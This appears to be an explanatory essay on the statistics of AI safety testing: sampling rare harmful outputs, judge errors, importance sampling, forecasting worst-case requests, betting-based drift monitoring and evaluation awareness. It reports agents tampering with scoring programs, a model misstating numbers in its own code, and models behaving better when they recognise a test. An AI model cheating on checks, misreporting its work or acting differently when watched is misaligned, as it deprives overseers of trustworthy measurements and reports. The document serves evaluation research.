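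Most safety benchmarks sample one or a few answers per request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1 from each of five small open models, after first taking one "greedy" answer at temperature 0. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection of harmful requests, without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). A small language model acted as the judge and scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Answers that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

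| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the rise may come from the change in temperature, since a greedy answer isn't a draw from the distribution at temperature 1. A single draw at temperature 1 would have been a cleaner baseline. The share in the last column can't fall as the number of draws grows. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with enough draws every model would reach 100%. Like pass@k for coding agents, the share means little without the number of draws.

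The number of draws also affected which model looked safer. With few draws, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 draws per request the order reversed. This can happen when one model's risk is concentrated in a few requests and another's is spread thinly over many. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of answering harmfully on each draw for 5% of requests and no chance for the rest, while model B has a 0.1% chance for every request. After one draw per request, A has given a harmful answer to about 2.5% of requests and B to about 0.1%. After 10,000 draws per request, A is at 5% and B is close to 100%.

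If users ask every request equally often, A still produces 25 times as many harmful answers as B. B is worse only when someone can ask the same question thousands of times, for example with a script. The probability of harm for each request is therefore more useful than the share of requests with at least one harmful answer, because we can use it to calculate both the average rate of harm and the effect of repeated asking.

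That probability depends heavily on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 313 requests, though it refused four. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such gaps, so the team checked 100 requests with fresh draws. With 100 draws each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. Testing only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk, however many draws are taken.

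### A judge that is wrong once in 10,000 outputs

With 313 requests and 10,000 draws, each model produces more than three million answers, far too many for people to read. The results depend on the judge, and the "at least one" measure is very sensitive to its false positives. Suppose a model is perfectly safe and the judge wrongly flags one output in 10,000, independently each time. The probability that it flags at least one of 10,000 answers to a request is

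1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

The perfectly safe model would appear to answer 63% of the requests harmfully, almost the same figure as Qwen2.5-7B.

Missed harm has a much smaller effect. If p is the true rate of harmful outputs, s the share of them that the judge catches and f the share of safe outputs it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

sp + f(1 − p)

A judge that misses half of the harmful outputs halves the first term, so the tester needs twice as many draws. False positives add a constant that doesn't shrink with p. If p is 1 in 100,000 and the false positive rate f is 1 in 10,000, about ten of every eleven flags are wrong. Even a tester who knows f exactly must detect a small rise above a background rate, as with the inverse test on a noisy quantum computer. That takes about 8 million draws for 80% power, compared with about 160,000 for a perfect judge.

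Angell and colleagues used the judge published with StrongREJECT and name judge error as a limitation, but they do not report checking the judge on the outputs in their own study. The judge gave a score of 0.75 to one answer they print. That answer warns that making a fake passport is illegal and then offers to list the general steps, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is harmful.

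The table gives some evidence about the size of the error. The same judge found at least one harmful answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. If it were equally likely to wrongly flag any safe output from any model, its false-positive rate could hardly be much above 1 in 50,000, and errors would explain less than a quarter of the figure for Llama-3.1-8B. But the judge might err more often on some models than on others. For instance, a model that adds general information to its refusals produces more borderline text than one that refuses in a single sentence.

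Other judges are unstable enough to make this a practical worry. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested models that read a record of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, then return a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". They ran each prompt three times at temperature 0 to get a baseline for how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same. Then they reworded the policy in ways that three annotators had certified as equivalent. The rewordings changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the baseline. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases.

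Those results covered four small, cheap judges. A larger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdict no more often after an equivalent rewording than on an identical rerun, yet 31% of its changes were still on clear cases. These percentages don't carry over directly to the StrongREJECT judge, because it has the easier job of telling a refusal from an answer and because Weng and colleagues chose half of the cases in their largest sample for their conflicting human labels. Still, no sample of this size could show that a judge is good enough for 10,000 draws, since a judge with no errors on 500 cases could have an error rate of 0.6%, 60 times the rate in the example.

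To wrongly flag no more than 1% of safe requests over 10,000 draws each, a judge must have a false-positive rate of about one in a million. Confirming that rate in advance takes about three million safe outputs with known labels. It is far easier to have a person read the flagged outputs. The "at least one" measure needs only one confirmed harmful answer per request, so for Llama-3.1-8B a person might have had to read only a few hundred answers. Running the judge again on each flagged answer would remove most random errors, but not those the judge makes consistently on the same text.

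People can also misjudge flagged outputs when they read them quickly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher describes skimming runs that a grader had flagged as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and assuming the grader was wrong. Closer inspection showed that the flags were right, because the model had misstated numbers in its own code.

### Importance sampling

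Even with a perfect judge, plain sampling is slow. To estimate a rate to within about 10%, a tester needs around 100 harmful outputs, which takes a million draws at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws from a different distribution, the proposal Q, in which harmful outputs are common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each output by how probable it is under the target model P relative to Q:

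estimated rate = (1/N) Σ h(x) P(x)/Q(x), with x drawn from Q

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge labels output x harmful and 0 if not. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the same kind of likelihood ratio that Price and colleagues used to compare inference engines.

Suppose there is only one harmful output. The target produces it once in 10,000 draws and the proposal half the time, so its weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A tester draws 100 outputs from the proposal and gets the harmful one 47 times. The estimate is 47 × 0.0002/100 = 0.000094, which is 6% below the true rate. Sampling directly from the target would take about a million draws for similar precision.

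Real savings are much smaller because there are many harmful outputs and the proposal doesn't raise them all equally. Split the same total rate between two outputs:

| Harmful output | Probability under target | Probability under proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00008 | 0.5 | 0.00016 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |

In 99 out of 100 experiments with 100 draws each, B never appears and the estimate is close to 0.00008, which is 20% too low. In the remaining one, B appears and the estimate is about 0.002, or 20 times the true rate. The average over all experiments is correct, but nearly every experiment gives an estimate that is too low, and nothing in its draws shows that B is missing. If the proposal never produced B at all, the estimate would stay too low however many draws were taken.

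The ideal proposal would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the rate of harmful outputs, so one draw would be enough to find it. Nobody knows how to sample from that distribution, so Angell and colleagues approximated it with a version of the target model whose internal activations they shifted to make it refuse less often. A strong shift produces more harmful text, but that text is less like what the target would write, and the weights become erratic.

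They kept the two models close by mixing some of the target's token probabilities into every step, and they could also switch to the unmodified target after the first few tokens. After the switch, both models give each token the same probability, so only the opening tokens affect the weight. Mixing also guarantees that the proposal can produce everything the target can. This guarantee is weak, because if the target makes up half of the mixture at each step, a 20-token output could still be up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times less likely under the proposal than under the target.

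Angell and colleagues chose the strength of the shift, the mix and the handover point by searching on 10% of the requests. With 1,000 draws per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain draws, and they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer draws across their experiments. They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to 20 leading questions for each trait. The method was at least as accurate as plain sampling on these questions at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behavior.

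The evidence for the saving is good at moderate rates and weak at the lowest ones. One harmful answer in 10,000 plain draws gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so agreement with it proves little. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful answers. Some published estimates are far too low to check by plain sampling. One is 5 × 10⁻¹², and a tester would need about 600 billion plain draws for a 95% chance of seeing a single harmful answer at that rate. An estimate that low could mean that the model is very safe on that request, or that the proposal missed harmful answers that the model does give.

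Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge either. It estimates how often the judge would flag the target's outputs, including the false positives.

The method needs the probability of each output under both models, and this way of building the proposal also needs the weights. Customers of the leading closed models have neither, so only the developers, or testers they give access to, could use it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* had earlier applied importance sampling to a related problem in small models, where each input had one fixed output and the goal was to find rare inputs that lead to a particular output. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes Logit Path Extrapolation, another way to estimate the probability of a rare behavior.

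### Forecasting the worst request

A developer who knows the risk of each test request still has to estimate the risk of new ones. Suppose 1% of requests carry a probability of harm above some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new requests will exceed it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 requests. Angell and colleagues used this approach on their reworded requests and closely predicted the worst risk among 70% of them from the other 30%. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request probably fell on both sides, which makes prediction easier. The approach also gives no useful answer for thresholds above the highest risk in the test set, because no test request exceeds them.

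Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extend the curve beyond the test set:

1. For each test request, find the probability p of the harmful output.
2. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
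4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the riskiest of n requests.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability p of e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.005%) and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of e⁻⁷ (0.09%). The factor is then 0.7, so the forecast is e⁻⁴·⁹ (0.7%) for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 3% for the riskiest in 100,000.

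The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the tail forms a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to this family. Their theoretical reason is only an analogy with how a model's training error falls as computing power grows, so the evidence for the assumption is mostly how well the forecasts work.

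To test the forecasts, the team generated up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and measured how four Claude models responded. In forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the predictions of the worst risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the predictions that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time, and its misses tended to be larger.

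Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a single pass through the model gives that number exactly. A model can reveal the same information in many other words, so this probability understates each request's risk, although the trend may be similar. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. However, a keyword search can wrongly count an answer as harmful when it mentions the word in a warning.

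All these forecasts assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as the test requests. Attackers can break this assumption because they change their requests when the old ones fail. A forecast from ordinary requests can't account for a new kind of jailbreak that appears once in a million, because nothing in the test sample resembles it. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* adds that a trend measured over different prompts may reflect variation in the prompts' harmfulness more than variation in a model's outputs in one situation.

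The forecasts must also extrapolate further than they have been tested. Jones and colleagues tested them over at most three orders of magnitude, but a month at a million requests a day is 30 million requests, about 4.5 orders of magnitude more than a test of 900. The line used to extrapolate is also fitted to only ten points.

### Comparing small rates of misconduct

Customers often want to know which of two models misbehaves less. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes such comparisons in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The rate was 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

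By the two-sample form of the 1/δ² law, with p(1 − p) as the variance of a single run, the numbers of runs needed at a 5% significance level and 80% power are:

| Rates | Independent runs per model |
|---|---|
| 0.8% and 8.0% | about 120 |
| 0.8% and 4.1% | about 340 |
| 0.8% and 1.1% | about 16,400 |

With 340 runs of each model, the tester expects about 3 cheats from GPT-6.2 Astra and 14 from Fable 5.2. Telling apart two rates ten times smaller, 0.08% and 0.41%, would take about 3,500 runs of each. For a fixed ratio between the rates, the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the rates, because the comparison depends on how many cheats the tester sees. At such low rates, the grader's accuracy matters as much as the sample size. If the grader wrongly flagged one honest run in 200, false positives would make up more than half of a measured rate of 0.8%.

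Gray Swan's runs aren't independent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. With one variant per scenario, each model would make 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's score of 1.1% isn't, so there are probably more runs. Even with more runs, an agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, almost exactly Fable 5.2's score. Fable 5.2's result could therefore come from a single weakness that another set of scenarios might not reveal.

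Repeated runs in the same scenarios can't settle this. If runs within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, even unlimited repeats provide no more information about new scenarios than 125 independent runs would, well short of 340. Pairing the two models' runs by scenario could recover some of the loss. On a different cheating benchmark, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had an average cheating rate of about 10%, almost all of it from two environments.

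Large public contests have the same problem, with people instead of scenarios. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models to try to break their safeguards, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with 94% probability. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 26% of them ever succeeded. Either a small group made most of the attempts, or success depended heavily on who was attacking. In both cases, the attempts provide far less information than the same number of independent draws, and a contest with different participants could produce a noticeably different rate.

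## Monitoring a deployed model for changes in behaviour

A comparison of misconduct rates describes the models as they were on the day of the test. Providers later update the weights, move to new hardware, rewrite hidden instructions and sometimes break something by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that infrastructure bugs in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A regulator who has approved a model, or a customer who depends on it, therefore has to keep testing, but an ordinary statistical test becomes unreliable when repeated.

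### Thirty nightly tests

Suppose a regulator tests a model every night at the 5% level, with fresh draws each time, and the model never changes. Each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 nights is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

Over a year, the regulator should expect about 18 false alarms. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests limits false alarms over a fixed period. Thirty tests at 0.17% each have at most a 5% chance of producing any false alarm, but each needs about twice as many draws as a test at 5% to have the same power. The regulator must also decide in advance when the monitoring will end, and each night's test uses no evidence from earlier nights.

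Pooling all the draws so far and repeating the test on the growing sample doesn't prevent false alarms either. They accumulate more slowly because the samples overlap, but they still accumulate. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often tests raise false alarms on simulated monitoring streams in which nothing changed. Rerunning a z-test at the 5% level on the most recent data after each new observation, a common practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams built from one dataset and 67% of those built from another. A test based on betting, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 10% over the whole stream, did so in 3% of streams.

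### Betting against the null hypothesis

In a betting test, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the null hypothesis on every draw. The bets are fair if the null hypothesis is true, so a large profit is evidence against it.

Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs were harmful when the regulator approved it, and the worry is a rise to 3%. After each draw, the auditor multiplies the wealth by the likelihood ratio for 3% against 1%. A harmful output multiplies the wealth by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and a harmless one by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the rate is still 1%, the average factor is

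0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1

so the auditor gains nothing on average. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20. Three harmful outputs in the first 17 draws are enough, as are four in the first 72.

Statisticians call the auditor's wealth a test martingale. It starts at 1, never becomes negative and, under the null hypothesis, has an expected value after the next draw equal to its present value. An e-value is any nonnegative quantity whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1, such as the wealth at the moment the auditor stops. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, trace the idea to Jean Ville, who proved in 1939 that, under the null hypothesis,

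P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 0.05, 1/α is 20. To prove the bound, suppose the auditor stops when the wealth reaches 20, or at a distant deadline if it never does. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the average wealth at the end is 1. If a share f of runs reaches 20, those runs alone contribute at least 20f to the average, so f can't exceed 1/20.

An ordinary 5% test limits false alarms at only one sample size, chosen in advance. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, so the auditor can check after every draw, stop early, or extend the test because the result looks promising.

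*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that the inequality alone doesn't permit switching to a different experiment halfway through. Such switches are still safe in the betting framework of Ramdas and colleagues if each new bet is fair given everything seen so far. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this to let auditors choose new test cases based on earlier failures.

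### How long an alarm takes

The wealth grows by multiplication, so its logarithm grows by addition. If the true rate has risen to 3%, the expected growth per draw is

0.03 ln 3 + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132

The alarm requires log wealth to grow by ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 230 draws. The exact average is nearer 260, because the harmful output that triggers the alarm usually pushes the wealth well past 20. This overshoot also makes the false-alarm probability over an endless run about 3.5%, below the guaranteed limit of 5%.

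The betting test loses some power because it allows looks at any time. A fixed test of these two rates needs about 260 draws for 80% power at the 5% level, while the betting test needs about 380. However, half of its alarms come within 180 draws, and a regulator who has seen no alarm after 380 can keep sampling.

No other bet grows faster on average when the true rate is 3%. A regulator rarely knows the new rate in advance, though, and a bet designed for the wrong one can fail badly:

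| Rate the bet is designed for | Log growth per draw if the true rate is 3% | Approximate draws to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0109 | 270 |
| 3% | 0.0132 | 230 |
| 5% | 0.0083 | 360 |
| 6% | 0.0035 | 860 |
| 10% | −0.0234 | usually never |

The bet designed for 10% loses too much on every harmless output, and harmful ones are too rare to make up the loss. A bad bet reduces the test's power but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because it is still fair under the null hypothesis.

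One remedy is to split the starting unit across several bets. If the auditor puts a quarter of it on each of four rates and one of them is right, the total wealth is at least a quarter of what the right bet alone would have earned. The alarm then takes at most about 105 more draws on average than it would with that bet alone. Another remedy is to estimate the new rate from past draws and update the bet after each one. Ramdas and colleagues warn against using the raw observed rate. If the first 50 outputs are all harmless, that rate is zero, and a bet on zero loses everything at the first harmful output. The estimate has to stay above zero because the wealth can't recover from such a loss.

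### A change that comes later

The calculation so far assumes that the rate rose before monitoring began. If the model instead behaves well for months, the auditor's wealth shrinks. At a harmful rate of 1%, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.0092 per draw, so after 1,000 draws the wealth is typically about 1/10,000. If the rate then rises to 3%, the alarm takes about 930 draws, because the auditor first has to recover the lost wealth.

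*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by restarting the bets. One version resets the wealth to 1 whenever it would fall lower. Another starts a new one-unit bet at every draw and adds up the winnings from all of them. With endless restarts, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee concerns how often false alarms happen, usually measured by the average run length, the average number of draws before a false alarm. With an alarm threshold of 10,000, the average run length is at least 10,000 draws, and a rise to 3% takes about 700 draws to detect, however long the model behaved well before.

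The alternative is to limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) explains that this often slows detection. The right choice depends on what happens after an alarm. An occasional false alarm is acceptable if it only leads to a closer look, but much less acceptable if it automatically takes a product off the market.

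### Behavioral shift auditing

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a betting test for a regulator who certified a model and can now reach it only through an API. It works on any behavior that a program can score from 0 to 1:

1. Send the same prompt to the certified model and the current one, and score both answers. Call the scores b and b′.
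2. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε, where φ is a small neural network and ε is the tolerance.
3. Raise the alarm if the wealth has reached 20.
4. Retrain φ on all the scores so far, so that the next bet exploits whatever difference has appeared, and repeat.

If the two models have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, and the bet is fair when ε is 0. The network's outputs stay between −½ and ½, so a single loss cannot wipe out the auditor's wealth. The tolerance ε reduces the return on every bet, so the auditor profits in the long run only if the network finds an average difference greater than ε. The null hypothesis is therefore that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε, where the distance is the largest difference in average output that any network of the allowed kind could produce.

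In their main experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models by fine-tuning them on harmful answers, saving ten versions of each during fine-tuning. They scored toxicity with an automatic classifier and set the tolerance to zero. For Llama3-8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. Detecting more toxic versions took fewer prompts, often only hundreds.

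To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. In 24 runs per model, each of up to 4,000 prompts, the betting test raised one false alarm for Llama and none for the other two models. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard two-sample test that they repeated after every batch of 25 prompts, raised two for Llama, none for Mistral and two for Gemma. Over all 72 runs, the betting test raised one false alarm and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised four, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ville's inequality and Li's larger contrast are much better evidence for the betting test than this comparison.

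Richter and colleagues used a tolerance above zero to test five versions of Llama that they had fine-tuned on tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five had become more toxic. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was more toxic than a publicly available "uncensored" Llama. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the test detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. It detected a version less often as the tolerance approached that version's true distance from the original.

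The regulator still needs answers from the certified model. If the provider might stop offering that model, the regulator has to collect and store enough answers at the time of approval. The test is also unsuitable for detecting a backdoor that acts only on a secret phrase, because ordinary prompts won't trigger it.

### When the judge changes

The program that scores the answers may be a language model behind an API. If the provider updates that model, the scores can shift even though the monitored model has not changed. An update that makes the scoring more lenient can also hide a real decline in the monitored model's answers.

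Li addresses this with 200 "anchors", fixed answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one anchor for every five new items, and a second betting test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores. A change in the monitored model can't affect the anchors, so an alarm from this second test indicates that the judge has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, most average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after about 500 new items and 100 rescored anchors.

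The way people use the model can change too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in prompts, retrieved documents and tools among the possible causes of drift. Sending the same prompts at every check removes the first cause, but it also misses problems that appear only with new kinds of request.

### One token an hour

Scoring hundreds of answers is expensive for a customer who wants to check many endpoints every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) instead send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages each token's log-probability over several requests and compares the averages from two periods.

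The team tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. Its AUC was 0.915, meaning that a comparison with an altered model gave stronger evidence of a change than a comparison of the original with itself about 92% of the time. The Hamming test had an AUC of 0.670 with ten answers per prompt. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks costs $0.14 with log-probabilities and $146 with the Hamming test.

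Over more than four months, the team watched 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Nobody knows how many were real. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. An alarm required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations, so ordinary noise probably explains few of the 37. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

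*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* removes that requirement with "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At temperature T, the probability of the first token is

1/(1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is its lead in score over the second. Suppose the tokens are tied, and an update gives one of them a lead of 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which takes about 310,000 draws to detect by the 1/δ² law. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to more than 99.99%, and a handful of draws is enough. Without a near-tie, the model gives the same token before and after a small update, and the prompt reveals nothing. The choice of prompt matters here as much as the choice of basis does for a qubit.

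Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that give more than one answer. They then draw 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs. Each later check draws three answers per input, 15 in total, and measures their average total variation distance from the reference. In tests on altered models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that also used only output text reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

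They found border inputs on 78% of 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints. In a separate 23-day trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which requests for Mistral-7B were redirected to a different model with 14 billion weights. The method can't monitor recent Claude models, because they don't accept low temperature settings.

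With only fifteen draws per check, repeated checks again lead to false alarms. If each of the five prompts is an exact tie between two outputs, its three draws all agree by chance a quarter of the time. All five prompts show agreement in about one check in 1,000, which looks exactly like a real change. An hourly monitor that raised an alarm each time would give about nine false alarms a year. In the trial, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, which makes such a coincidence very unlikely but delays the alarm.

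### How much change matters

Both methods can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is far too small a change to matter to most users. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial edit to how the provider converts tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Such a monitor is useful for deciding when to run a fuller audit, but its alarms don't show that a model has become worse.

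More draws make this problem worse. Suppose an update raises the harmful rate from 1% to 1.05%. A bet designed for that rise would need about 240,000 draws to raise an alarm, and a service with a million uses a day would collect them in under six hours. An auditor with that much data will detect almost every update, so monitoring needs a stated tolerance, just as one-off audits of APIs needed a composite null.

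Richter and colleagues based their tolerances on differences that users already accept. The tolerance of 0.0038 is the estimated distance between Llama's toxicity scores under two ordinary sampling settings. For translation, they used the distance between Llama with and without worked examples in the prompt. This gave a tolerance of 0.0072 for the 8-billion-weight Llama, and the test distinguished that model from a better translator in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. The same rule gave the 70-billion-weight Llama a tolerance of 0.0604, over eight times as large, and the test found no difference from another translation model in up to 600 prompts. The estimated distance also grew as the network received more training data, so a tolerance of 0.0038 has no fixed meaning outside this setup.

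A distance also ignores direction, and a model that becomes less toxic can set off the alarm too. For a regulator, a limit on the harmful rate itself is easier to justify. The auditor replaces the original 1% in the bet with the highest acceptable rate, and the test stays valid for every rate at or below it. If the true rate is 3%, the approximate number of draws to an alarm is:

| Highest acceptable rate | Draws to an alarm |
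|---|---|
| 1% | 230 |
| 1.5% | 510 |
| 2% | 1,350 |
| 2.5% | 6,200 |

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tests a one-sided rule of this kind for detecting a loss of accuracy after an update. In simulated streams, the rule detected 651 of 660 losses of at least 2 percentage points within 5,000 examples, and it detected about 92% in experiments with real language models. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 streams where the new model was at least as accurate as the old one. The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.12% on the false-alarm rate for such streams.

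## A model that can tell it is being tested

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't monitor its use yet and has to rely on tests. Every sample-size formula so far assumes that the draws in a test come from the distribution the tester wants to measure. This assumption is reasonable for a coin, because the reason for a toss doesn't affect the result. But a language model's output distribution depends on its input, and inputs written for a test often look different from those of real users. The model can therefore produce harmful outputs at a different rate in tests than in use.

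Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. The measurement problem requires only that some cue separate tests from use and that the model's output distribution depend on that cue. The model need not have intentions, although the name suggests a mind that does.

### Equal likelihoods

Suppose model A never produces harmful outputs. Model B has the same output distribution as A on every input a tester would send, but answers 5% of real requests harmfully. Whatever outputs x₁ … xₙ the tester collects, the likelihood ratio is

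P_B(x₁ … xₙ)/P_A(x₁ … xₙ) = 1

A statistical test rejects the null hypothesis, that the model is A, for certain sets of outputs. Each set is as probable under B as under A, so a test that rejects the hypothesis 5% of the time when the model is A also rejects it 5% of the time when the model is B. The power therefore equals the significance level however many outputs are drawn. A tester who began with a 10% suspicion that the model was B should still have that suspicion after a perfect record.

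As with a phase error in a qubit, the tester needs a different kind of measurement, using either inputs that resemble real use or access to the inside of the model.

### The error that more draws don't remove

Most gaps between testing and use are partial. Let p be the rate of harmful outputs in tests and p + b the rate in use. The fraction observed in n test draws scatters around p with variance p(1 − p)/n, and it misses the rate in use by a further b. Because the scatter averages zero, the squares of the two errors add up, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is

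√(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a model answers 5% of requests harmfully, but never does so when it recognizes a request as a test. If it recognizes 60% of the test requests and never mistakes a real request for a test, the test measures a harmful response rate of 2%, and b is 3 percentage points.

| Draws | Sampling error | Total error | Chance that the 95% interval contains 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.40 points | 3.31 points | 87% |
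| 1,000 | 0.44 points | 3.03 points | less than 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.14 points | 3.00 points | practically zero |

From about 22 draws onward, the gap is the larger part of the error. More draws narrow the interval around the wrong number, so the larger tests are more misleading than the small one.

Partial recognition is less of an obstacle if the tester only wants to find one harmful output. By the 1/p law, that takes two and a half times as many draws at a measured rate of 2% as at 5%. Partial recognition is riskier when comparing models. If a new version still has a 5% rate in use but recognizes 90% of the tests, the measured rate falls from 2% to 0.5%. With about 860 draws of each version, the comparison would then have 80% power to detect an improvement that doesn't exist in use.

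### Recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing an evaluation, stating that recognition and acting on it. The three can occur at very different rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured the first two for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for any discussion of grading or oversight and for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

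| Measure | Alignment tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 62–76% | 0.12% |

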